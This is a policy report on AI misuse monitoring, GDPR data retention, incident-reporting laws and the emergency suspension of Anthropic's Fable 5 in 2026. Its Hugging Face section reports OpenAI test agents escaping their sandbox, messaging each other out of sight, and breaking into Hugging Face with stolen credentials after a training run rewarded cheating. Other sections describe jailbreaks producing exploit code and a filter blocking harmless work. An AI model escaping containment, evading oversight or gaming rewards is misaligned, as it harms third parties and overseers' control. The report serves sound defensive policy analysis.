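In August, Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research contrasted the two companies in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. The companies are now closer, because Anthropic lets eligible customers hold the case too. Gogia also pointed out that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining something. "Zero" retention under either scheme therefore means that the developer keeps nothing, while the customer must hold and protect up to a month of sensitive records.

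### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects personal data, so it doesn't cover a company's source code or trade secrets unless they identify people. CX Today therefore makes too broad a claim when it reports that banks, hospitals and law firms couldn't adopt Anthropic's models because storing proprietary data violates the GDPR. Even for personal data, the law sets no fixed limit, whether zero days or 30, on how long a company may keep it. The company must have a stated purpose, collect no more than that purpose needs, and delete the data when the need ends.

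The company also needs a legal basis for safety monitoring, which for a private company would probably be "legitimate interests". It would have to show that its interest is genuine, that the processing is necessary, and that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. A recital in the GDPR accepts strictly necessary and proportionate processing for network security as a legitimate interest. This supports a search for stolen credentials fairly well. A search for biological weapons work is not network security, so the company would have to justify it under the general three-part test.

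The new systems complicate the argument that a developer must keep the data itself to detect misuse. That argument is weaker if customer-held logs catch misuse just as well, and stronger if they miss attacks that span several customers. A regulator would need evidence on detection rates to decide, and neither company gives any in its descriptions of its system.

Some customers face stricter conditions. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests when performing their official tasks, so a ministry would need another basis, usually in legislation. Health data requires an additional justification. Professional secrecy can also limit who may read a document, wherever it is stored. Customers with such limits on privileged legal material and drug-safety reports told Anthropic that they therefore wanted their own staff to review alerts.

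For many companies, the immediate obstacle in June was their contracts. If a customer hires AWS to process personal data, AWS needs the customer's authorisation before it brings in another processor. If Anthropic used the prompts for a safety purpose of its own, it might count as a "controller", a company legally responsible for deciding why and how to use the data. InfoQ's list of the resulting work for a regulated customer includes amending the data processing agreement, updating the list of companies that handle the data, and checking the legal basis for each use. The law allows this work, but it takes time. InfoQ quotes one German practitioner who called the sharing requirement a "deal breaker".

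The GDPR lets companies send personal data outside the EU if the European Commission has found the destination's protection adequate, or if they use approved contract terms and check that these work in practice. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher quoted by InfoQ, worried that US authorities could demand retained data from Anthropic. They could demand data from Amazon too, even if it is stored in Frankfurt. Customer-held encryption keys protect the stored copy if the provider can't use them without the customer, but the monitoring software still has to decrypt the text to analyse it.

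Developers openly monitor content in Europe. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy*, for example, lists monitoring what users submit as a way to prevent misuse. The policy is evidence of the company's practice but doesn't show that a regulator has approved it.

### Residency rules and monitoring

A rule that data must stay in a place doesn't by itself forbid software there from checking the data for misuse. On Bedrock, AWS stores the retained records in the region that processes the request, and customers set retention separately for each region. A French bank could therefore keep both its prompts and the monitoring in one EU region, if the model it wants runs there. If the bank lets AWS route requests among several regions, AWS may keep 30-day records in more than one country.

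Sometimes a customer's own policy is stricter than any law it cites. The AWS post about the customer that insisted on London, which the Hong Kong college HKU SPACE republished, cites no law requiring this. Anthropic's retention rule doesn't apply to the older models available in London, so the customer could keep zero data retention but accidentally missed the additional monitoring that came with Fable.

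OpenAI links residency and monitoring more directly. To store data in a region outside the US, an API customer generally has to sign a contract amendment and get approval for controls that limit OpenAI's normal abuse logs. In Japan or Australia, for example, the customer must choose either zero data retention or "Modified Abuse Monitoring". Both keep most prompts and answers out of those logs. In Europe, the customer can instead choose one of the options under which OpenAI retains content for safety checks.

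This is good evidence that local storage can reduce what a developer sees. But the reduction comes from OpenAI's product rules, which the company could change even if no country changed its laws. OpenAI may also process account data and usage statistics outside the chosen region, so it could still notice a sudden rise in traffic from a stolen key.

The AWS European Sovereign Cloud is harder to assess. AWS publishes its retention guide on that cloud's documentation site but warns that features may differ there. The guide does not list the models available, so it is not evidence that Fable runs in the sovereign cloud. A customer should separately check whether the model is available, what the retention settings are and where monitoring takes place.

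Other customers do face legal limits on where they keep data. In December, AWS and Anthropic began offering Claude on AWS-run machines in customers' own buildings. One early adopter, the Turkish bank Akbank, is subject to such limits, according to *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026). Neither AWS nor Anthropic can access the prompts there. Most of the Claude models on offer are exempt from the 30-day rule, but Fable will also be available in a limited number of regions. Anthropic applies the rule wherever it offers Fable, so a site running Fable would need either monitoring that runs entirely inside the building or an exemption. Wheatley doesn't report which the companies chose.

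### What customer-held logs keep and lose

Customer-held logs are a clear gain for a bank that would otherwise insist on zero data retention. Without them, the bank would use an older model or the temporary exception, and nobody would compare its requests over time. The logs allow software to detect an employee who tries 300 variations of a jailbreak or an agent that starts to probe internal databases.

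The bank's staff may also judge alerts better than the developer's staff. They know whether a colleague had permission to test a system's defences, and they can compare an alert with login records, door passes and the employee's job. They can keep the evidence for longer than 30 days. Storing each bank's prompts separately avoids one large collection that would be especially attractive to thieves.

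These advantages depend on having people to review the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says the customer now has to staff the alert queue. A company that makes a million requests a day, with one false alarm per 200,000 requests, would get five false alarms daily, which would take two and a half hours to review at half an hour each. A large bank can manage that easily, but a small hospital may leave the alerts unread.

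Sending alerts to the customer works badly if the customer is misusing the model. A front company set up to run cyberattacks would receive the warnings about its own misuse, and so would a dishonest administrator in an honest firm. Both developers limit these arrangements to approved organisations, which should exclude most front companies but not dishonest administrators. OpenAI would at least see that alerts were accumulating. Anthropic should explain whether it would see this too, since a customer misusing the model has good reason not to report the alerts.

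The most serious loss is the ability to connect different customers' accounts. Suppose an attacker steals access keys from ten companies and makes 30 attempts at misuse with each. Each company's log would contain only 30 unusual requests, which may be too few to trigger an alert. If all ten logs did trigger alerts, OpenAI could notice ten alerts in similar categories in one week, but its staff couldn't compare the prompts to see whether one person wrote them.

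Software could make that comparison if it had permission to read all ten logs. Both developers cite misuse across accounts as a reason for their systems, but neither says whether its software combines records from different customers. The comparison is harder across clouds, because an attacker who reaches Claude through Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own platform leaves part of the evidence with each company, and each runs its own monitoring. AWS already withholds Bedrock records from Anthropic by default, so customer-held storage is only one cause of the divided evidence.

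A developer could recover some of these connections by sending its searches to the data. Once it knows about an attack, it could give customers a detector to run on their own logs and ask them to report only the number of matches. This would work for known attacks and would have helped after Amazon's report in June. It is much less useful for finding a new attack whose parts look harmless in each customer's log.

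Customer-held logs also contribute less to future fixes. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't use these conversations to train its models or classifiers. If a bank employee discovers a new jailbreak, the bank may stop that employee while everyone else remains exposed, unless the bank chooses to share the prompts.

The monitoring software also needs updates. Sai Deep Tetali, an engineer who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the challenges that private safety checks still face in his conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. He also discusses remote attestation, here applied to the software that reads the customer's data. If the customer approves one exact version, each new detector may need fresh approval, and a site that postpones approval will keep running detectors built for older attacks.

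On the ministry's closed network, even the category and severity of an alert can't leave automatically. The ministry would have to run the detector itself, bring in new versions with its other updates, and have someone with clearance to read the results. Its staff could catch misuse, but the developer would learn about it only if they reported it.

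## Reporting and sharing incidents across borders

When staff at a locally hosted deployment find a dangerous fault in a model, a regulator may want a report so it can investigate. Everyone else who runs the same model needs a warning, because their copies probably have the same fault. Incident laws mainly cover the report to the regulator, and most apply only after the fault has done harm.

### What the laws require

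The EU's AI Act has separate duties to report "serious incidents" for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, and for the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". It defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

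California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a "critical safety incident" the same way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

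China's tightest deadlines come from a general rule on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, which covers AI services along with other networks.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incident with a likely link to the system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Authority in the country where it happened, or the EU's AI Office | Officials must protect trade secrets and security information |
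| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Same |
| EU code of practice for those models | Serious incident involving the model | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Same | Same |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public-records requests; the state may pass reports to the federal government |
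| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Broadly follows California's |
| China, cybersecurity incidents | Incident above a set size, such as a leak of over a million people's data | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other operators | Sector regulator and police for critical infrastructure; provincial cyberspace office for most others | No channel to foreign operators |

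The EU deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems will probably have little effect before December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date. But the July 2026 amendments postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act, as Feretzakis and Papaspyridis note, and those sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk.

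The duty for general-purpose models already applies. The code of practice is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they meet the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it.

When a system is hosted locally, much of the reporting deadline can pass before the developer learns of an incident. For high-risk systems, the 15-day deadline runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current Act. If a hospital runs a tool on its own machines and takes 12 days to tell the vendor, the vendor may have only three days left to report. The vendor can submit an incomplete report first and complete it later.

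A quick repair can also destroy evidence. Under the Act, a provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes, but it doesn't have to wait for their permission. Installing an urgent fix could have the same effect, even though it isn't an investigation, so a local operator should save the old weights, filters and logs first.

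The country that hosts a system may not be the first to hear about an incident there. Under a change the European Union made in July 2026, providers that built both a high-risk system and its underlying model will in many cases report incidents to the AI Office. The office must then inform the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an American developer with a representative in Ireland had an incident in France, the office would have to tell Ireland. The paragraph of the law that sets this duty doesn't require the office to tell France, although it could still do so.

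Stricter conditions apply to sharing information outside the EU. The Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this provision. They also find that some US state laws restrict sharing in the other direction, by limiting what a state can pass on from developers' reports about models used internally. A warning sign in such a report might therefore stay in one state agency.

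### Warning others who run the same model

The postponed sections of the AI Act will require some direct warnings about high-risk systems. An organisation that identifies a serious incident while using such a system will have to tell the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. A provider that finds its system doesn't meet the Act's requirements will have to correct it and inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations that use it. If a hospital in Lyon identified a serious incident, it would have to tell its vendor, which might then have to warn a hospital in Turin.

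If the developer of a general-purpose model learns of a serious incident with it, the EU AI Act requires the developer to tell the AI Office, but not the cloud company or national partner that runs the same weights. The US state laws don't require developers to tell these operators either. Developers that sign the code of practice agree to tell downstream companies and users how to report incidents. This helps information reach the developer, but it doesn't require the developer to pass it on to other operators.

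Chinese law could prevent some warnings from crossing borders. Under rules from 2021, nobody may give undisclosed information about a vulnerability in a network product to a foreign organisation other than the product's supplier. The rules predate chatbots and don't settle whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. If it does, a company in Shanghai could tell a foreign developer about a jailbreak but couldn't privately warn a foreign bank that used the same model.

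Several voluntary channels exist, but none of them is a good way to send an urgent warning to a national partner:

- The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, published a common framework for incident reports in February 2025. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. It helps countries describe incidents in the same terms but doesn't deliver alerts. The OECD also runs an incident monitor that draws on news stories, so it learns of an incident only after the press does.
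- The international network of national AI institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU. It works mainly on joint testing and measurement. Its founding members did not include Switzerland or the United Arab Emirates, both of which have customers who need local processing.
- The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Microsoft, Google and Amazon belong, so a warning could reach the companies behind the largest clouds. The French companies that run Google's and Microsoft's technology under French control do not.

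Anthropic is drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The June draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A shared score would let an operator in another country judge the urgency of a warning without seeing the original conversation. Anthropic also promised a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock and a programme for outside researchers to submit them.

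On September 4, legislators from California, New York and Illinois called on leading AI companies to form an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

A national partner can put a duty to warn in its contract with the developer without waiting for an international pact. The clause should bind both sides and set a deadline, such as 24 hours after the developer confirms a serious jailbreak. It should also name a person on each side who can receive the details, including at weekends.

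### A jailbreak in a partner-run deployment

Suppose a French company runs an American developer's model in a sovereign cloud, where one customer offers a public chatbot. An engineer at the French company notices that a user has got the chatbot to write working attack code, which nobody has used yet. Probably no law in the table requires a report, because there has been no harm and the model hasn't deceived its developer. If somebody later used the code to shut down a hospital's systems, the developer might have only two days to report under the European code.

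A careful engineer could still warn everyone who needs to know:

1. The engineer saves the original conversation in France and works out which part of the prompt defeats the safeguards.
2. The engineer writes a new prompt that uses the same technique but none of the user's words, tries it 20 times, and records how often it works.
3. The French company sends the developer the technique, the new prompt, the success rate, a severity score and the exact versions of the model and filters.
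4. The developer tries the prompt on its own service. If it works there too, the fault probably affects every copy. If it doesn't, the French settings or filters may be to blame.
5. The developer warns the cloud company that serves a London bank, and a courier takes the warning and the fix to a defence ministry with a closed network.

The developer can make the repair without most of the sensitive information:

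| Fact | Can it leave the country? | Does the developer need it for the fix? |
|---|---|---|
| Technique, shown with a new prompt | Usually | Yes |
| Severity score and success rate | Usually | Yes |
| Model and filter versions | Usually, but on a classified network they may themselves be secret | Yes |
| Original prompts and answers | Only after checks for personal data, trade secrets and professional secrecy | Rarely |
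| User's identity | Not routinely; the police can request it through legal channels | No |
| Classified use of the model | No | No |

Investigators may still need the user's identity to connect attacks in several countries. The French company should send the technique to the developer at once and handle the identity separately. Otherwise, the technique could be delayed for a week while lawyers review the release of a name that the developer doesn't need for its filter.

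On a closed network, someone with the right authority has to declassify even the rewritten prompt before it can be shared. The prompt may reveal little, but the fact that a ministry uses a certain model for a certain task could be secret. The ministry could shorten the delay by agreeing in advance on a standard form with fields only for the technique, severity and version, so that its security officer would check three fields rather than a full incident report.

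Any organisation along the way can fail to pass on a warning. The chatbot's owner may keep its own logs and leave an alert unread, or the French company may fear losing customers if it admits a fault. The developer may consider the jailbreak minor because it tested only in English, and the cloud company may treat the warning as confidential and withhold it from the bank.

Suppose the warning has to pass from the chatbot's owner to the French company, then to the developer, the cloud company and finally the bank. If each of these four handovers has a 90% chance of success, the warning reaches the bank only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If the chatbot's owner also had a direct line to the developer that worked half the time, independently of the other route, the developer would hear of about 90% of such cases instead of 81%, and the bank would hear of about 73% instead of 66%.

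The most important handover is the one to the developer, because only the developer knows most of the other operators.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

An incident in July 2026 tested voluntary disclosure between companies. During an OpenAI test of hacking ability, AI agents escaped the test environment. In search of answers, they used software flaws and stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and also on GPT-5.6 Sol.

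The companies disclosed the incident in stages:

- **July 16:** Hugging Face announced the intrusion in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had found that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not which model. It had reported the attack to law enforcement, and it advised its users to replace their access tokens.
- **July 21:** OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it. The company had received a security alert on July 19 and made the connection to Hugging Face the next day.
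- **July 28:** OpenAI added that it had told the maker of a software product about a previously unknown flaw that the models had exploited. It was also informing other services after finding that the models had used four accounts on them.
- **August 26:** OpenAI published a technical report. The evaluator METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research published their own investigation the same day.

The August findings changed the account. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an OpenAI team had seen in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders of the response didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its importance. They had the affected software rebuilt and resumed the tests. The agents soon set up another board, and on July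 11 they broke into Hugging Face. The warning had not passed between teams within one company, even though no border or secrecy law prevented them from sharing it.

The investigations also found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, rather than the one or two suggested by earlier accounts, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI found that a training run had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, which may have contributed to the agents' behaviour.

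Three outside researchers spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI and concentrated on July 7 to 13, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a copy of their findings on the blog beSpacific. OpenAI could redact the findings, but the researchers wrote that, apart from exceptions they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

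OpenAI issued its first public statement one day after it made the connection, much sooner than a 15-day deadline would have required. The fuller account came 36 days later. A company can therefore admit an incident quickly and still leave other operators without the details they need to look for the same behaviour.

The law played little part in these disclosures. At a hearing on August 10, an official from California's emergency office testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

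It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the incident in Europe, and whether it did. The code's five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach would have ended on July 25 if it applied and ran from the day OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI's July post and its updates mention contacts with Hugging Face, the software maker and other services, but no report to the AI Office. OpenAI may have filed one confidentially.

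Voluntary disclosure also lets the company choose what it reveals. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give full details. The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

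### Why the responders used their own model

Hugging Face wanted AI models to help analyse a record of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. Its staff first tried leading models through commercial services, but the services' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. They finished the work in hours instead of the usual days, without sending the attacker's data or the stolen credentials outside the company.

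This is a strong argument for keeping a capable local model ready. If Hugging Face had sent its logs to OpenAI's service, it would have given evidence of the attack to the company whose models had carried it out, before anyone knew those models were responsible. A bank or ministry might have even stronger reasons to keep such logs on its own systems.

Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack from its own records, but it didn't learn which model was behind it until OpenAI checked its own records. OpenAI had that evidence because it ran the attacking models itself. If the attacker had run a downloaded model on private machines, there might have been no developer with records to search.

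The same freedom from filters would help an attacker, who could use GLM-5.2 to analyse stolen credentials as easily as Hugging Face used it to investigate the theft. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this problem mathematically. When a developer restricts a model, attackers gain an advantage if they find a substitute faster than defenders do. In the paper's example, which uses assumed figures, skilled attackers take an average of about 1.05 years to find one and defenders take about 1.43. Commey warns that an advantage for attackers doesn't by itself justify releasing a model, because release also helps less skilled criminals and nobody can recall the copies.

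Hugging Face found its substitute during the response, so it lost far less time to the filters than defenders lose in Commey's example. A smaller company without the chips to run GLM-5.2 could have had no substitute. Developers can reduce this problem by approving defenders in advance for versions with fewer restrictions. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack. Advance approval would prevent blocked requests, but defenders would still have to send their logs to the provider.

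### Who hears first

Anthropic made several promises to the US government on June 30, when it regained permission to offer its newest models abroad. When it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly and notify "appropriate government counterparts". It will let officials test the new safeguards it builds in response, and it will show them its threat reports before publication. It will also take part in a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

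In its post, Anthropic makes these promises to the US government and no equivalent promise to any other state, though it hopes the arrangement could become a template for global coordination. The governments of France, Japan or Australia could therefore learn of a serious jailbreak later than the US government, even with the same model running in a local data centre.

Some governments have other ways to learn of a jailbreak. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested Anthropic's safeguards for years and may find one itself or hear of one informally. The EU has a legal right to reports of serious incidents, but a jailbreak that hasn't yet caused harm probably doesn't qualify. Most other countries depend on a contract or the developer's goodwill for early notice.

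Telling one government first makes a leak less likely than telling several at once, and US agencies have the staff to test a new safeguard. But some US agencies also carry out hacking operations abroad, so a foreign ministry may not want them to learn of an unrepaired flaw in a model it uses before the ministry does.

Early notice helps only those who can act on it in time. Commey's paper gives a condition for a head start: defenders must have their protection in place before attackers obtain the capability independently and before it becomes public. The same condition works for a jailbreak warning. Let *d* be the average number of days defenders need to install a fix, *a* the average number before attackers learn of the flaw, and *T* the number until publication. If both waiting times follow the exponential distribution that Commey uses, the chance that defenders finish first is

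(1/*d*) ÷ (1/*d* + 1/*a*) × (1 − e^(−(1/*d* + 1/*a*)*T*)).

If publication comes after 14 days and attackers take 30 days on average, a cloud operator that needs 10 days has about a 63% chance of finishing in time, while an isolated ministry that needs 60 days has about a 17% chance. An operator that hears of the flaw only on publication day has no head start.

Telling more governments could cause more leaks. If these leaks cut the attackers' average time from 30 days to 15, the cloud operator's chance would fall from 63% to 54%, but every other operator that needed 10 days would also have a 54% chance, instead of none. With these invented numbers, wider notice is clearly better unless the US copies are far more important than all the others. The developer could reduce the leaks by sending foreign operators a filter and a severity score first, and sending the technique itself only to those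 who need it for testing.

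## Withdrawing a model in an emergency

If a fault is too dangerous to leave in place while the developer builds a fix, the developer has to withdraw the model. That means stopping every copy, telling users, moving them to a substitute, and later restoring the service in a sensible order. Developers have months to do this in a planned retirement, but Anthropic had to do most of it in one evening when the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

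Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic had given it only to a few partners for defensive security work.

### Stopping every copy

Anthropic received the order on Friday, June 12, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, three days after it released the models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the models to any country or foreign person, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). This covered a customer in Lyon, a Canadian programmer on a work visa in Chicago, and some of Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic failed to comply, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being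 diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

US citizens could still lawfully use both models, but they lost access too, because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no quick way to tell them from foreign users.

Anthropic posted a notice on its status page at 8:50 pm, about three and a half hours after the order arrived, according to a copy in Pulsetic's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). At 9:26 pm, AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke both models "for all users in all regions", according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, the same day (GitHub, 2026). Access may have ended somewhat earlier or later than these announcements.

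AWS had announced Fable 5 in two regions, northern Virginia and Stockholm (Channy, 2026). A customer who had chosen Stockholm to keep its data in Europe lost access to the model along with everyone else.

Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) include Fable 5's arrival on June 9 but, as of June 30, had no entry for its suspension. Google may have told customers another way, but anyone who built an inventory from those notes would have listed a model that no longer worked.

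### Moving users to a substitute

Anthropic's other models stayed available, so many customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8. GitHub listed it and two smaller models as alternatives. These substitutes ran in Copilot with zero data retention, whereas Fable 5 had required data to be kept for 30 days, so switching also removed some of the monitoring.

Customers first had to find everything that used the withdrawn models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide to the suspension, advised them to check aliases, test systems and rules that automatically choose a model, as well as the obvious model names. Software set to use the newest Claude model, for example, might have relied on Fable without naming it. The firm also recommended checking whether a supplier was still sending requests to a suspended model, and recording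 when access ended and what replaced it.

A bank or hospital may have to test a substitute model before relying on it. It may also have promised its customers that it would use a particular model. Both problems are much easier to settle before an emergency.

The substitute model also needs enough computing capacity. IsDown (2026) lists elevated errors on Opus 4.8 starting 73 minutes after Anthropic's suspension notice. The sudden arrival of Fable users could have caused them, but Opus 4.8 had similar errors earlier that week, so the timing is only weak evidence of this.

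The disruption was fairly mild because Fable 5 had been out for only three days. *Europe is arguing about AI sovereignty and missing the actual problem*, an opinion piece from the technology company HTEC, warns that the next model withdrawn could be one that has been part of a product for two years. By then, the product's instructions, tests and cost estimates may all depend on how that model behaves. HTEC recommends building a fallback for the riskiest product first and testing it with real work.

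### What the two sides disputed

In one case, the Amazon researchers' jailbreak also got Fable 5 to write code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on June 11, according to media reports summarised in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to run the tests.

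The government's formal concern, according to Lutnick's letter, was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models. White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable 5, and had issued the order reluctantly after he refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat.

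These accounts can be partly reconciled, because officials could have asked for a repair that day and then set a very short deadline. They disagree more clearly about how serious the jailbreak was.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company later tested other models on the same problems. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack.

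This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and matching those outputs doesn't rule out a variation of the jailbreak that would unlock something only Fable 5 could do. Semafor, cited by Nolan, reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said officials had not raised Chinese access with it.

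A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. If so, an approval before release didn't protect customers from losing the model three days later.

### A repair with more false alarms

Anthropic's new classifier stopped the jailbreak in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous.

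Suppose that users make 10 million coding requests a day and 1,000 of those requests use the jailbreak. A classifier that stops 99% of the attacks would block 990 and miss 10. If it also blocked an extra 0.5% of harmless requests, that would be about 50,000 a day, or roughly 50 for every attack it stopped. That much disruption would be hard to justify if the jailbreak were as minor as Anthropic believed, but worth accepting if each successful attack could damage a power grid.

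According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the case for a worldwide suspension looks weaker, but only Anthropic's summary of the tests is public.

Some users soon complained that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions and more coding tasks than before, according to the newsletter article *Fable's Return and Fallout*. In *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, Zheng (2026) told customers of the web company Vercel that the model itself hadn't changed, and advised them to set up another model to answer requests that Fable 5's filters blocked.

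### Restoring access

Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards. On June 26, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies could then use the model.

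This order of return made sense because the government could name every organisation that would have Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. The worldwide shutdown had happened because Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality. The exemption avoided this problem because Anthropic could check which organisation a request came from.

On June 30, Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day.

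Amazon's cloud restored access to Fable 5 with almost no delay. The model was answering requests there by 06:50 UTC on July 1 (11:50 pm on June 30 in San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters), according to Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Vercel restored access on July 1, and GitHub announced restored access in Copilot the same day. Google's and Microsoft's clouds followed "soon after", according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, which doesn't give exact dates.

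Fable 5 was only partly available when it first returned to Amazon's cloud. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, found it listed as active in five regions, which included Ireland and Tokyo but not Stockholm, one of the two launch regions. Classmethod confirmed that the model worked only through a US route. The global route failed, and a newer way of connecting returned "not found" errors in all five. A customer should therefore send a test request through its usual route before announcing that the service is back.

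### The same order and other copies

Anthropic could obey the order within hours because it and its cloud partners controlled every copy of the model. That central control also meant that a rule about foreigners led to a shutdown for everyone. If Anthropic had kept a separate copy for US organisations that had already checked their staff, it might have left that copy running, much as it restored Mythos 5 to selected organisations two weeks later.

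Copies outside Anthropic's control would have posed the opposite problem. The answers below are hypothetical because nobody had offered Fable 5 in most of these forms.

| Copy | Would the order have stopped it? | Could the new classifier have reached it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud region abroad, controlled by a US company | Yes, as in Stockholm | Yes, once the controls ended |
| Sovereign cloud run by a national partner | Only if the partner agreed or a US supplier could cut it off | Perhaps only with a US licence |
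| Machines in the customer's building, managed by the supplier | Probably, if the supplier could stop them or withhold a key | Perhaps only with a US licence |
| Static copy on a foreign ministry's closed network | No, unless the ministry chose to stop it | By courier, perhaps only with a US licence |
| Downloaded open weights | No | Only if the holder installed it |

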